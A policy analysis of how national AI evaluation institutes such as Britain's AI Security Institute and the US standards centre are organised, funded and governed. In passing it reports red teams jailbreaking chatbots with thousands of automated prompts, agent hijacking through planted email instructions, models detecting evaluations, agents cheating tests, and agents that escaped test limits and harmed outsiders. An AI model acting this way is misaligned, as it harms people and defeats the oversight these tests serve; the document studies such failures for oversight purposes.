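# Building a national AI evaluation and assurance institute: where to put it, how to fund it, and what happens when demand exceeds its capacity

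## What does a national AI evaluation institute do, and what does it need?

A national AI evaluation institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, so that the government does not have to rely on evidence from the companies that sell them. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, or "the UK institute"). Its roughly 100 staff work mainly on the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. It mainly tests systems from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

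The first institutes grew out of diplomacy in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year, and later recalled that the pace of AI surprised even them. In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), and leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models. By the spring of 2024 AISI had tested one frontier model before its release, and in February 2025 it was renamed the AI Security Institute. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time as the UK. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri,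 2026) counts ten other countries that now have similar bodies, often set up with British help.

### One test from start to finish

Evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it can fail and how well its safeguards work. Testers run the system and record what happens. When they act as attackers and look for weaknesses, this is usually called red teaming. Assurance is the broader work of checking and vouching for claims about a system, including through audits, certification and document review. For example, an auditor may check whether a developer's staff follow the company's own safety policy without ever using the model.

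Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star reported that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing.

Access of this kind can go well beyond a login to a chatbot. In earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI received tools and details of safeguards that the companies do not make public. In cyber tests at the UK institute that OpenAI described in August 2026, OpenAI's models ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. The testers wanted to measure what the models could do for somebody who got round the classifiers, and they would have learned little about that from refusals, which mainly show that the classifiers work.

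The testers then give the model two kinds of task. The simpler ones are narrow, and each has an estimate of how long a human expert would need, so AISI can express a model's ability as the length of task it can finish. The harder ones are cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to break into step by step. One simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed a range of this kind. Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model that is still changing), which became the first to complete both of the UK institute's ranges. The assessment of how dangerous the model is therefore changed between two versions of the same product.

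The UK institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. It shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the corporate attack, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the simulated network had no active defences. The published result is therefore much weaker evidence about attacks on a bank with a security team on shift than about attacks on a badly guarded company.

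Testers examine a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists safeguard checks alongside the benchmark tasks and the ranges. These checks test whether a determined user can wear down a model's refusals. The New York Times reporter watched a team try this on the subject of anthrax. When the chatbot declined, the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it stopped refusing. The same red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers give such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. For safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI describes this exchange as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any single launch.

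### What an institute may do, and what it may forbid

These bodies are best known for testing models, but an institute can have at least four other functions. One is to develop methods and give them away. For example, one AISI tool saves computing power by continuing an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stopping it where they are precise enough. Another is to help set standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help developers work out good practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but states that it does not aim to mandate requirements.

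The institute can also license outside assessors. A discussion draft published in Washington in June 2026 would have the US centre license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems under a government licence or designation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that California gave that job to its Government Operations Agency. The paper argues that someone other than the assessors must certify evaluators and validate methods, since an IVO cannot credibly certify itself. The same concern probably applies to an institute that tests models and also licenses its competitors.

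Advising ministers is the least visible function and may be the most consequential. On 29 November 2026 AISI, the UK institute, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Burnham had already read parts of it aloud to MPs, in a session transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In the passage he chose, AISI warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development.

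None of these functions includes the power to stop a release. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the UK institute meant its evaluations as early warnings, did not label models "safe" or "unsafe", and left developers to decide whether to release them. That is still the position. The UK institute has no regulatory power, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models, completed in August 2026, is also voluntary.

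The power to demand a model for testing is separate from the power to block its release. A law could give the first to an institute and leave the second with a minister, a regulator or a court. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, according to Kalkar and colleagues, government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The institute would not need the power to block a release under such a law, but its findings would trigger that power, and a developer whose product was delayed would have a strong reason to challenge the test. The institute may therefore need stronger evidence than it would need to give advice.

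### Staff, computing power, secure facilities and access

Founding an institute is easier than building its technical capacity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

Staff are the hardest resource to obtain. The UK institute pays up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000) below the senior leaders, and many of its recruits gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call the job a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they do not plan to stay for a career. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers and their existing contractors. A new institute therefore recruits largely from the industry it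 will test.

Computing power matters more than it did two years ago because testers now evaluate AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Testers usually cap the number of steps, the time or the money an agent may use. AISI explains that these caps once did little harm, since models got stuck early and a larger budget didn't help. But when AISI ran frontier models with large budgets on tasks from cybersecurity to healthcare, it found that fixed-budget tests can systematically underestimate what the models can do. This is the wrong kind of error for a safety body to make, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

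Secure facilities have to contain the models being tested and keep intruders out. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations, which had internet access by design, had taken sustained action against real people outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a redesign of the tests. Several teams worked on them, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and most evaluation activity could resume only around the start of October. Theft is also a risk, because evaluators have access to unreleased models. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises a study by the defence think tank RUSI, which warned that without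 standard procedures for revoking access, evaluators may keep it indefinitely.

The last input is the model itself, and an institute without legal powers depends on good relations with AI companies to get it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares their secrets too freely, if no law compels them to provide it. Governments can also block access. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By 11 October, the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from such testing, according to press reports cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

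### What evaluations cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) has the fullest set of public prices. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, one set of general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
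| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions of 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, one run each | about $40,000 |
| The same with 8 runs each | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | about $320,000 |

As the last two rows show, the total cost is the number of models multiplied by the number of benchmarks, the number of repeats and the price of a run. Nine models on nine benchmarks make 81 combinations. At an average of about $494 a run, running each combination eight times costs roughly $320,000. The repeats are worthwhile because they test whether an agent succeeds consistently. On one customer-service benchmark, agents that succeeded 60% of the time on a single run managed only 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row.

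Each test adds costs for computing power, grading, repeats, and the hours that specialists spend attacking the model. Other costs come before the first test and stay much the same however many follow. PaperBench needed a marking scheme with 8,316 criteria, and RE-Bench, another benchmark, collected 71 attempts by human experts as a baseline for comparison with AI models. This work can be reused for every later model until the tests become too easy. Secure facilities and software tools are also fixed costs. Payroll is fixed for the year but grows in steps, because a team can take on only so many models before the institute has to hire another team.

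Payroll is also large compared with the price of a benchmark. A hundred people at the UK institute's £145,000 ceiling would cost £14.5 million a year, about as much as sixty of the $320,000 exercises. This estimate is rough, since many staff presumably earn less than the ceiling and the leaders earn more. The benchmark prices also exclude the weapons specialists and sealed networks that a government test needs. Still, the comparison suggests that an institute spends most of its money on maintaining the ability to test, and a smaller part on any given test.

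The balance may shift towards computing. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling by between ninefold and 900-fold a year, according to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, so repeating last year's test gets cheaper. But an institute needs to find out the most that this year's model can do, and that gets more expensive because models perform better when more is spent on running them. There are also few shortcuts. Hugging Face reports that researchers can shrink older question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold or more and still rank models correctly, but that the saving for agent benchmarks is at most 3.5-fold.

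### The words for the money

An institute funded by appropriation receives money that the legislature grants from general taxation, usually one year at a time. The United States adds an earlier step, the authorisation, a law that permits spending up to a stated amount but provides no money. Congress can authorise $50 million for a body and then appropriate $10 million, or nothing.

A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole class of companies, set by a formula. Every frontier developer above some size might owe a small share of its revenue, whether or not the institute ever tested its models. A company pays a fee for a particular service it receives, such as one evaluation or one licence. Cost recovery is a rule that a charge, whether a levy or a fee, should cover the body's costs and no more. The institute's costs would hardly fall if it did fewer evaluations, so the fee for each one would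 have to rise. If fees alone had to raise the £50 million, each evaluation would cost £2.5 million at twenty a year and £5 million at ten.

### Six tests for any arrangement

Homes and funding sources differ in many details, but six tests catch most of what matters.

The institute needs technical competence above all, because a weak test that finds nothing reassures people without good reason, which is worse than not testing. Its staff must be able to find what a capable attacker would find and notice when a model is performing below its real ability. The UK institute already studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

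Even when developers grant access to their models, they can limit its depth and duration. The UK institute's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times from outside evaluators.

Independence from politicians means that the institute's head can report an unwelcome finding without losing their job or budget, and that ministers do not choose the results. Foreign politicians can also interfere, as the White House did when it blocked British testers.

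Independence from industry is harder to define. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. On that definition, an institute that runs its tests on a company's free computing credits has an independence problem, even if its staff are honest. Personal interests also matter. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, at considerable cost. By contrast, Matt Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, a House of Commons committee chair, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) and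 asked when stepping aside from individual decisions would no longer be enough.

An evaluation institute needs stable funding because a trained team and tested methods are expensive, take years to build, and can be lost in months. Adan and colleagues treat continuity as a separate condition of independence. An evaluator that cannot count on evaluating the next model is in a poor position to risk offending anyone with its findings on the current one.

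The last test is whether an arrangement can add testers, computing power and secure space about as fast as developers add models that need testing. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* acknowledged early on that the institute could not evaluate every released model and would choose which ones to test based on estimated risk. A bigger budget will not be enough where pay rules prevent hiring, or where the only qualified people already work for the developers.

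## What happens when the institute is a unit of a ministry?

The quickest way to set up a new institute is to put it inside an existing government department. The unit is not a separate legal entity. Its staff are civil servants, its funding is a line in the department's budget, and its director answers to a minister. Britain created the UK institute this way, and much of the evidence on this arrangement comes from its three years of operation.

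### A fast start

In spring 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on the most capable AI models and gave it £100 million. Ministers first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The chair of a parliamentary committee complained about the "continual name changes" at a hearing, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

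Ministers could do all this without new legislation. A British minister can create a team, fund it and appoint its head by administrative decision, whereas a public body with its own legal identity usually needs an Act of Parliament. ARIA, the research funder, needed one and did not legally exist until January 2023, almost two years after its announcement in February 2021. The taskforce became an institute in just over six months.

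Ministerial backing probably mattered at least as much. Developers had no duty to deal with the new body, but after Sunak had courted their chief executives in person, a request from the institute carried almost as much weight as one from the prime minister. The institute's link to the prime minister has outlasted Sunak's time in office. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to AISI. In September 2026 Leung became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

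The institute could also pay more than most of government. Its £145,000 ceiling is well above what the civil service normally offers a specialist who doesn't run a large team. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has been effective at bringing technical talent into government, even though the private sector pays more. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with those careers presumably came for early access to models and the chance to be heard in Downing Street, as well as the salary. A ministry that could offer only the same salary would struggle to hire them.

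The top job has been less settled. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had been at the institute only a few months when he looked back on its work in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The Star still described him as interim director in May 2026. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the AISI letter to the prime minister.

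### What the unit has produced

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer that the institute had tested over 30 models from leading companies by April 2026 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). That is roughly one model a month since its founding. Its budget was £66 million for 2025/26, with £60 million a year planned after that, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025). The number of models is a poor measure of how thoroughly each was tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a better measure from DSIT's annual report, which credits the institute's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

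The institute gathered its first two years of testing into a Frontier AI Trends Report. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* promoted the report as a source of hard data for a debate that had little. Two of the figures, highlighted by Computer Weekly, show that both models' cyber skills and their safeguards had improved. Models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier. The institute's red team still broke every safeguard it tested, but it needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across the board, compared with minutes for earlier generations of models.

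The capability figures were soon out of date, since Mythos Preview was finishing 32-step network attacks by the following spring. They are more useful as a series, because the same team tested successive models from rival companies. No developer can do that for its competitors' unreleased products.

A ministry unit also has a short route from a finding to a government decision. After the institute examined Mythos Preview, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders about the cyber threat. According to Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*, they cited the institute's finding that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any before it. Fewer company boards would probably have read the same result if an outside body had published it.

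The institute can do some of its research without anyone's permission. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The study tested whether developers can make such models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but users might be able to undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further after downloading it. A second study tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from a published paper. If they can, restricting access to the original tool provides less protection than it seems to.

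The institute also awards grants. Its first Challenge Fund, announced in March 2025 in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each to researchers anywhere in the world. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer that the institute not gradually become a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest asset and reviewing applications takes up their time.

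### Access by consent

To test any unreleased model, the institute depends on the voluntary cooperation of the company that owns it. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that the Commons science committee was worried by press reports that the institute could not get some developers' models before release. In July 2026 the same committee pointed to American restrictions on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

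In September, by Kelly's count, Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model. The first refusal appears to be one that the Financial Times reported and that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised with Burnham in the Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* covers that exchange. The second refusal came after the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them.

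The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Washington relented after 17 days. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan confirmed on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

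A 17-day hold could easily outlast the period in which a pre-release test is useful, since the institute's findings on Mythos Preview came out within a week of the announcement. The episode also complicates the case against putting the institute in a ministry, because ministers could take the matter up with Washington directly, which a university laboratory could not have done. But the institute is an arm of a foreign government, and the White House may have treated it as one for that reason.

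Relying on developers' consent also gives an institute a reason to be lenient with them. No public evidence shows that the UK institute has softened a finding for this reason, and it has published unflattering ones, but outsiders would have trouble telling if it had.

Australia is a useful comparison because it started later. According to The Star, it opened its AI security centre in 2026, also as part of a ministry. A country that starts late can use much of what others have built. Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, is free, and several national institutes already use it, including the American one. Access to developers' models is much harder to get, and no Australian government body got Mythos Preview in April. Australia can adopt the British institute's structure, but it lacks that institute's three years of dealings with the developers and has less to offer them than the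 UK does.

### A remit that ministers can change

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. The government said the renamed body would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament did not vote on this. Kyle informed it by letter and promised to put a copy in the libraries of both Houses (Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*).

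The institute's work changed less than its name. In his letter, Kyle still wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The Challenge Fund, launched the next month under a "renewed security focus", still paid for research on keeping autonomous systems under human oversight. So research on loss of control continued, but only because ministers wanted it to. A minister who thought loss of control fanciful could have dropped the research in the same letter.

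The department around the institute has changed too. The institute's website still describes it as a research organisation within DSIT. But Narayan now writes from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the prime minister, and in September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons science committee addressed a letter to him at both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Being close to the centre of government may well suit the institute at present, but it cannot protect that position, because it has no statute to stop a reorganisation from moving it.

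The November 2026 letter from De Zoete and Burnikell to Burnham is the best available test of whether such a unit can speak plainly to the ministers it serves. They told him that nobody has reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, and his office published this blunt warning. But Burnham had already decided to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The warning helped him, so it was an easier test than a finding that embarrassed his government would be.

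The letter also shows how an adviser's words can be confused with those of the politician who uses them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed to the institute the view that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that Byrne published, those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations, and the passage he had just read out called the prospect "highly uncertain". Anyone could check this because the full text appeared the same day, but much of a ministry unit's advice is private, so outsiders cannot check how it is quoted.

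### The law that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to change this through binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, a pledge that Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants Burnham to honour. Once in government, Labour told the Commons science committee that it agreed on the need for AI-specific legislation, would shortly consult on proposals and would put the institute on a statutory footing. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. On that wording, the promised law would have secured the institute's existence but given it no right of access to models.

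Ministers then became vaguer. In January 2026 they were asked in a parliamentary question what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute judged a serious risk for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan answered that AI should be regulated at the point of use, which means that the medicines regulator deals with AI in medicine, the financial regulator with AI in banking, and so on. This works tolerably for a diagnostic tool, but it is hard to see which regulator would be responsible when somebody asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent.

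Pressure on the government grew during 2026. In a Lords debate in June, a peer cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that has called the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and the science committee's chair asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. On 23 September Narayan wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the full range of interventions remained "under consideration". In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He had in mind the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government might strengthen to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks. The measures he announced did not include a right for the institute to demand models.

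The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Twelve days later Burnham proposed four principles as the start of a G20 agreement, including independent verification by experts who might work inside the AI companies. As of early December 2026 the UK institute has no statute, and none of these statements names a bill that would give it one.

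### What a statute would and would not fix

People debating a "statutory footing" for the institute often conflate protecting it from ministers with giving it power over companies, but these are two proposals that need separate arguments.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes protecting the AI institute by making it an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. The institute would advance the science of evaluation, promote international standards and support outside assessors. It would not regulate, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. That worry is reasonable, since developers show the institute unfinished models and unpublished safeguards partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. But the argument weakens each time a developer declines to show it a model. Parliament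 could also give the institute a right of access and leave penalties to another body.

Arm's-length status would protect the institute, but it would also lose some of the closeness to Downing Street that helped it gain access in 2023. It would be harder to redirect, too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build up Britain's private assurance firms, and they note that this would take a deliberate political decision to widen its mandate. A minister can currently make that decision quickly, but if the remit were fixed in statute, the change might need an amending Act.

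The argument for compulsory access is that voluntary access has already failed at least once. The difficulty, as the committee's MPs acknowledge, is that most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch there late or not at all. Such a law would probably not have secured access to the American models any sooner in September, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced both a British legal duty and a White House request, and would have had good reason to put the White House first.

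Legal compulsion may also produce more limited access than voluntary cooperation does. A statute can require a company to supply a model and documents by a certain date, but it is much harder to make the company's engineers explain how a safeguard works or lend testers internal tools. Some of the UK institute's most useful work has depended on that kind of help. A legal right to access would work best as a minimum, with companies continuing to provide further help voluntarily.

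*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI, including the UK institute, and argues that disclosure becomes less effective as systems become more capable. Recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and even full access to a model's parameters and training logs does not solve this. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and the paper presents the patterns it finds as hypotheses. If the argument is right, a legal right to the model is only as useful as its testers are skilled, and a statute that drove those testers away by putting them back on ordinary civil-service pay would do more harm than good.

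The law could also become outdated, since a threshold can be obsolete within a year. The Tony Blair Institute sensibly proposes a narrow bill that leaves thresholds, terms of access and reporting formats to be decided later. But if ministers make those decisions, they regain much of the control that the statute was supposed to remove. Parliament could avoid this by fixing the institute's purpose, the appointment of its head and its freedom to publish in the Act, and leaving only the technical details open to change.

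## What happens when it sits inside a standards agency?

The United States put its testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which already had a statute and a long-standing reputation. NIST keeps the country's reference standards for quantities such as mass and time and writes technical guidelines that companies follow by choice. It does not regulate companies. The centre itself has no statute. Like the UK institute, it began as an administrative decision, and the Commerce Secretary can reshape it without a vote in Congress. The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest that being part of NIST gives the centre little protection from politics.

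### The case for a measurement agency

Evaluating a model is a kind of measurement, and two teams can get different scores from the same test if they set it up differently. NIST has long dealt with such problems in other fields. Its March 2026 slides for an advisory committee list the centre's draft guidelines on making automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, along with publications on the statistics of test results and on monitoring models after release (NIST, 2026).

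The centre's work on agent hijacking shows what this approach adds. An AI agent that reads someone's email may obey an instruction that an attacker has planted there. To study this, the centre built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, so that testers could plant attacks without touching anybody's real mail. It also built a system that evolves attacks, basing each round on the most successful attempts from the last. The system measures how much effort it takes to break a model, which is more informative than whether one attack worked. NIST warns that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. A fixed list of attacks has this weakness because a developer can train a model to resist everything on the list.

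The other half of the case for a standards agency is access to models. By March 2026 the centre had three memoranda of understanding with frontier labs, which gave it privileged access to models before and after release. The labs waived the terms of service that forbid users to jailbreak a model or probe it for security flaws. In return, the centre shared its results with them confidentially so they could improve their safeguards. Developers get expert security testing from such an agreement and take little legal risk in signing it, because NIST cannot fine them or block their products.

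Developers seem to like this arrangement. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The request may well have been sincere, but a developer also has an obvious reason to prefer a tester without powers to a regulator.

The argument from access is weaker than it looks. The UK institute obtained similar access from inside a ministry, so the absence of penalties is probably what reassures developers, and a government can arrange that in several kinds of institution. NIST also shares a department with agencies that enforce rules. When the Commerce Department reorganised the centre in 2025, it told the centre to work with the department's other bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. A developer that shows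 NIST an unreleased model has to trust that the testers will keep what they learn to themselves.

NIST's openness also has a drawback. The department gave the centre the lead only on unclassified evaluations, but some of the most serious questions about weapons involve classified information. The centre therefore chairs a taskforce that includes the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security. It supplies the testing methods and relies on the other agencies for weapons experts. The centre can convene these agencies but has no authority over them.

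### Two new names

The first renaming came with a change of purpose. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced in 2025 that "standards and innovation" would replace "safety" in the centre's name. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick promised, although the centre's standards were voluntary.

The renamed centre would stay in NIST and keep much of its testing work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to evaluate the AI systems of America's adversaries, follow the international competition in AI, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That last task is hard to reconcile with testing, because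 if the centre finds a serious fault in an American model, foreign regulators can cite its report to justify the rules that the centre is supposed to oppose.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then named NIST in more than 25 actions, according to the agency. Many are ordinary technical work, such as building evaluations for national security, but others are plainly political. The plan calls for research into whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. Placing a testing unit in a standards agency therefore doesn't protect the unit's agenda from politicians, because they can order changes to the agency's technical documents.

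The second renaming looks more superficial. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and by October 2026 the centre's name had changed to match. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), also uses the new term and was last revised on 30 September 2026. Nothing public suggests that the new name changed what the centre tests.

### A centre without a permanent director

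Leadership changes did more damage. In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who lost the job within days. A successor resigned after a few months. As of November, according to ABC News, the centre had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

An acting director can keep the work going, but the centre loses a separate director who would normally argue with the head of NIST for staff, computing power and freedom to publish. One person now holds both jobs and has the rest of a large agency to run. The dismissal may also make the job harder to fill, since the dismissed director had barely started.

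The UK institute has also had interim leaders, but the US centre is much smaller, with about an eighth of the British budget, so each departure affects it more.

### The reports stop

The centre used to publish some of its results, including reports on the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, an account of the hijacking experiments with the code for repeating them, and research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations to get higher scores. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed another newspaper's account that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. About a month earlier, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the US government early access to their unreleased models, which gave it more to report on.

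The order is known only from unnamed sources, but there is better evidence that the centre stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News still described the centre as no longer publishing.

There are good reasons to withhold some capability reports. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and the centre's agreements with developers provide for confidential sharing of results. But the testers are best placed to judge which reports these reasons apply to, and a general halt takes that judgement away from them.

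It also undercuts the main reason for choosing a standards agency, which is that other laboratories trust a measurement when they can examine the method and repeat it. In March 2026 the centre was collecting public comments on its guidelines for transparent and reproducible evaluations, but by the summer it could not show the public how it applied them to the models that mattered most. The Associated Press story draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the results with the public and sets safety standards. Nobody outside government can now look up what the US centre found in a new American model.

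### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report there to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time it hired and lost a director within days.

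The Associated Press account of 8 November describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials told the AP that it was informal and that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages. Both rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre. The basic fact is still probably right, because the sources had different reasons to talk. One was a White House official who defended the change, and the others were former officials who feared repercussions for current staff.

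The US centre is legally a unit of NIST, and NIST's head is its acting director, but its senior people answer at least partly to the White House. Nobody has published the terms of this arrangement, so an outsider cannot tell who has the final word on a finding.

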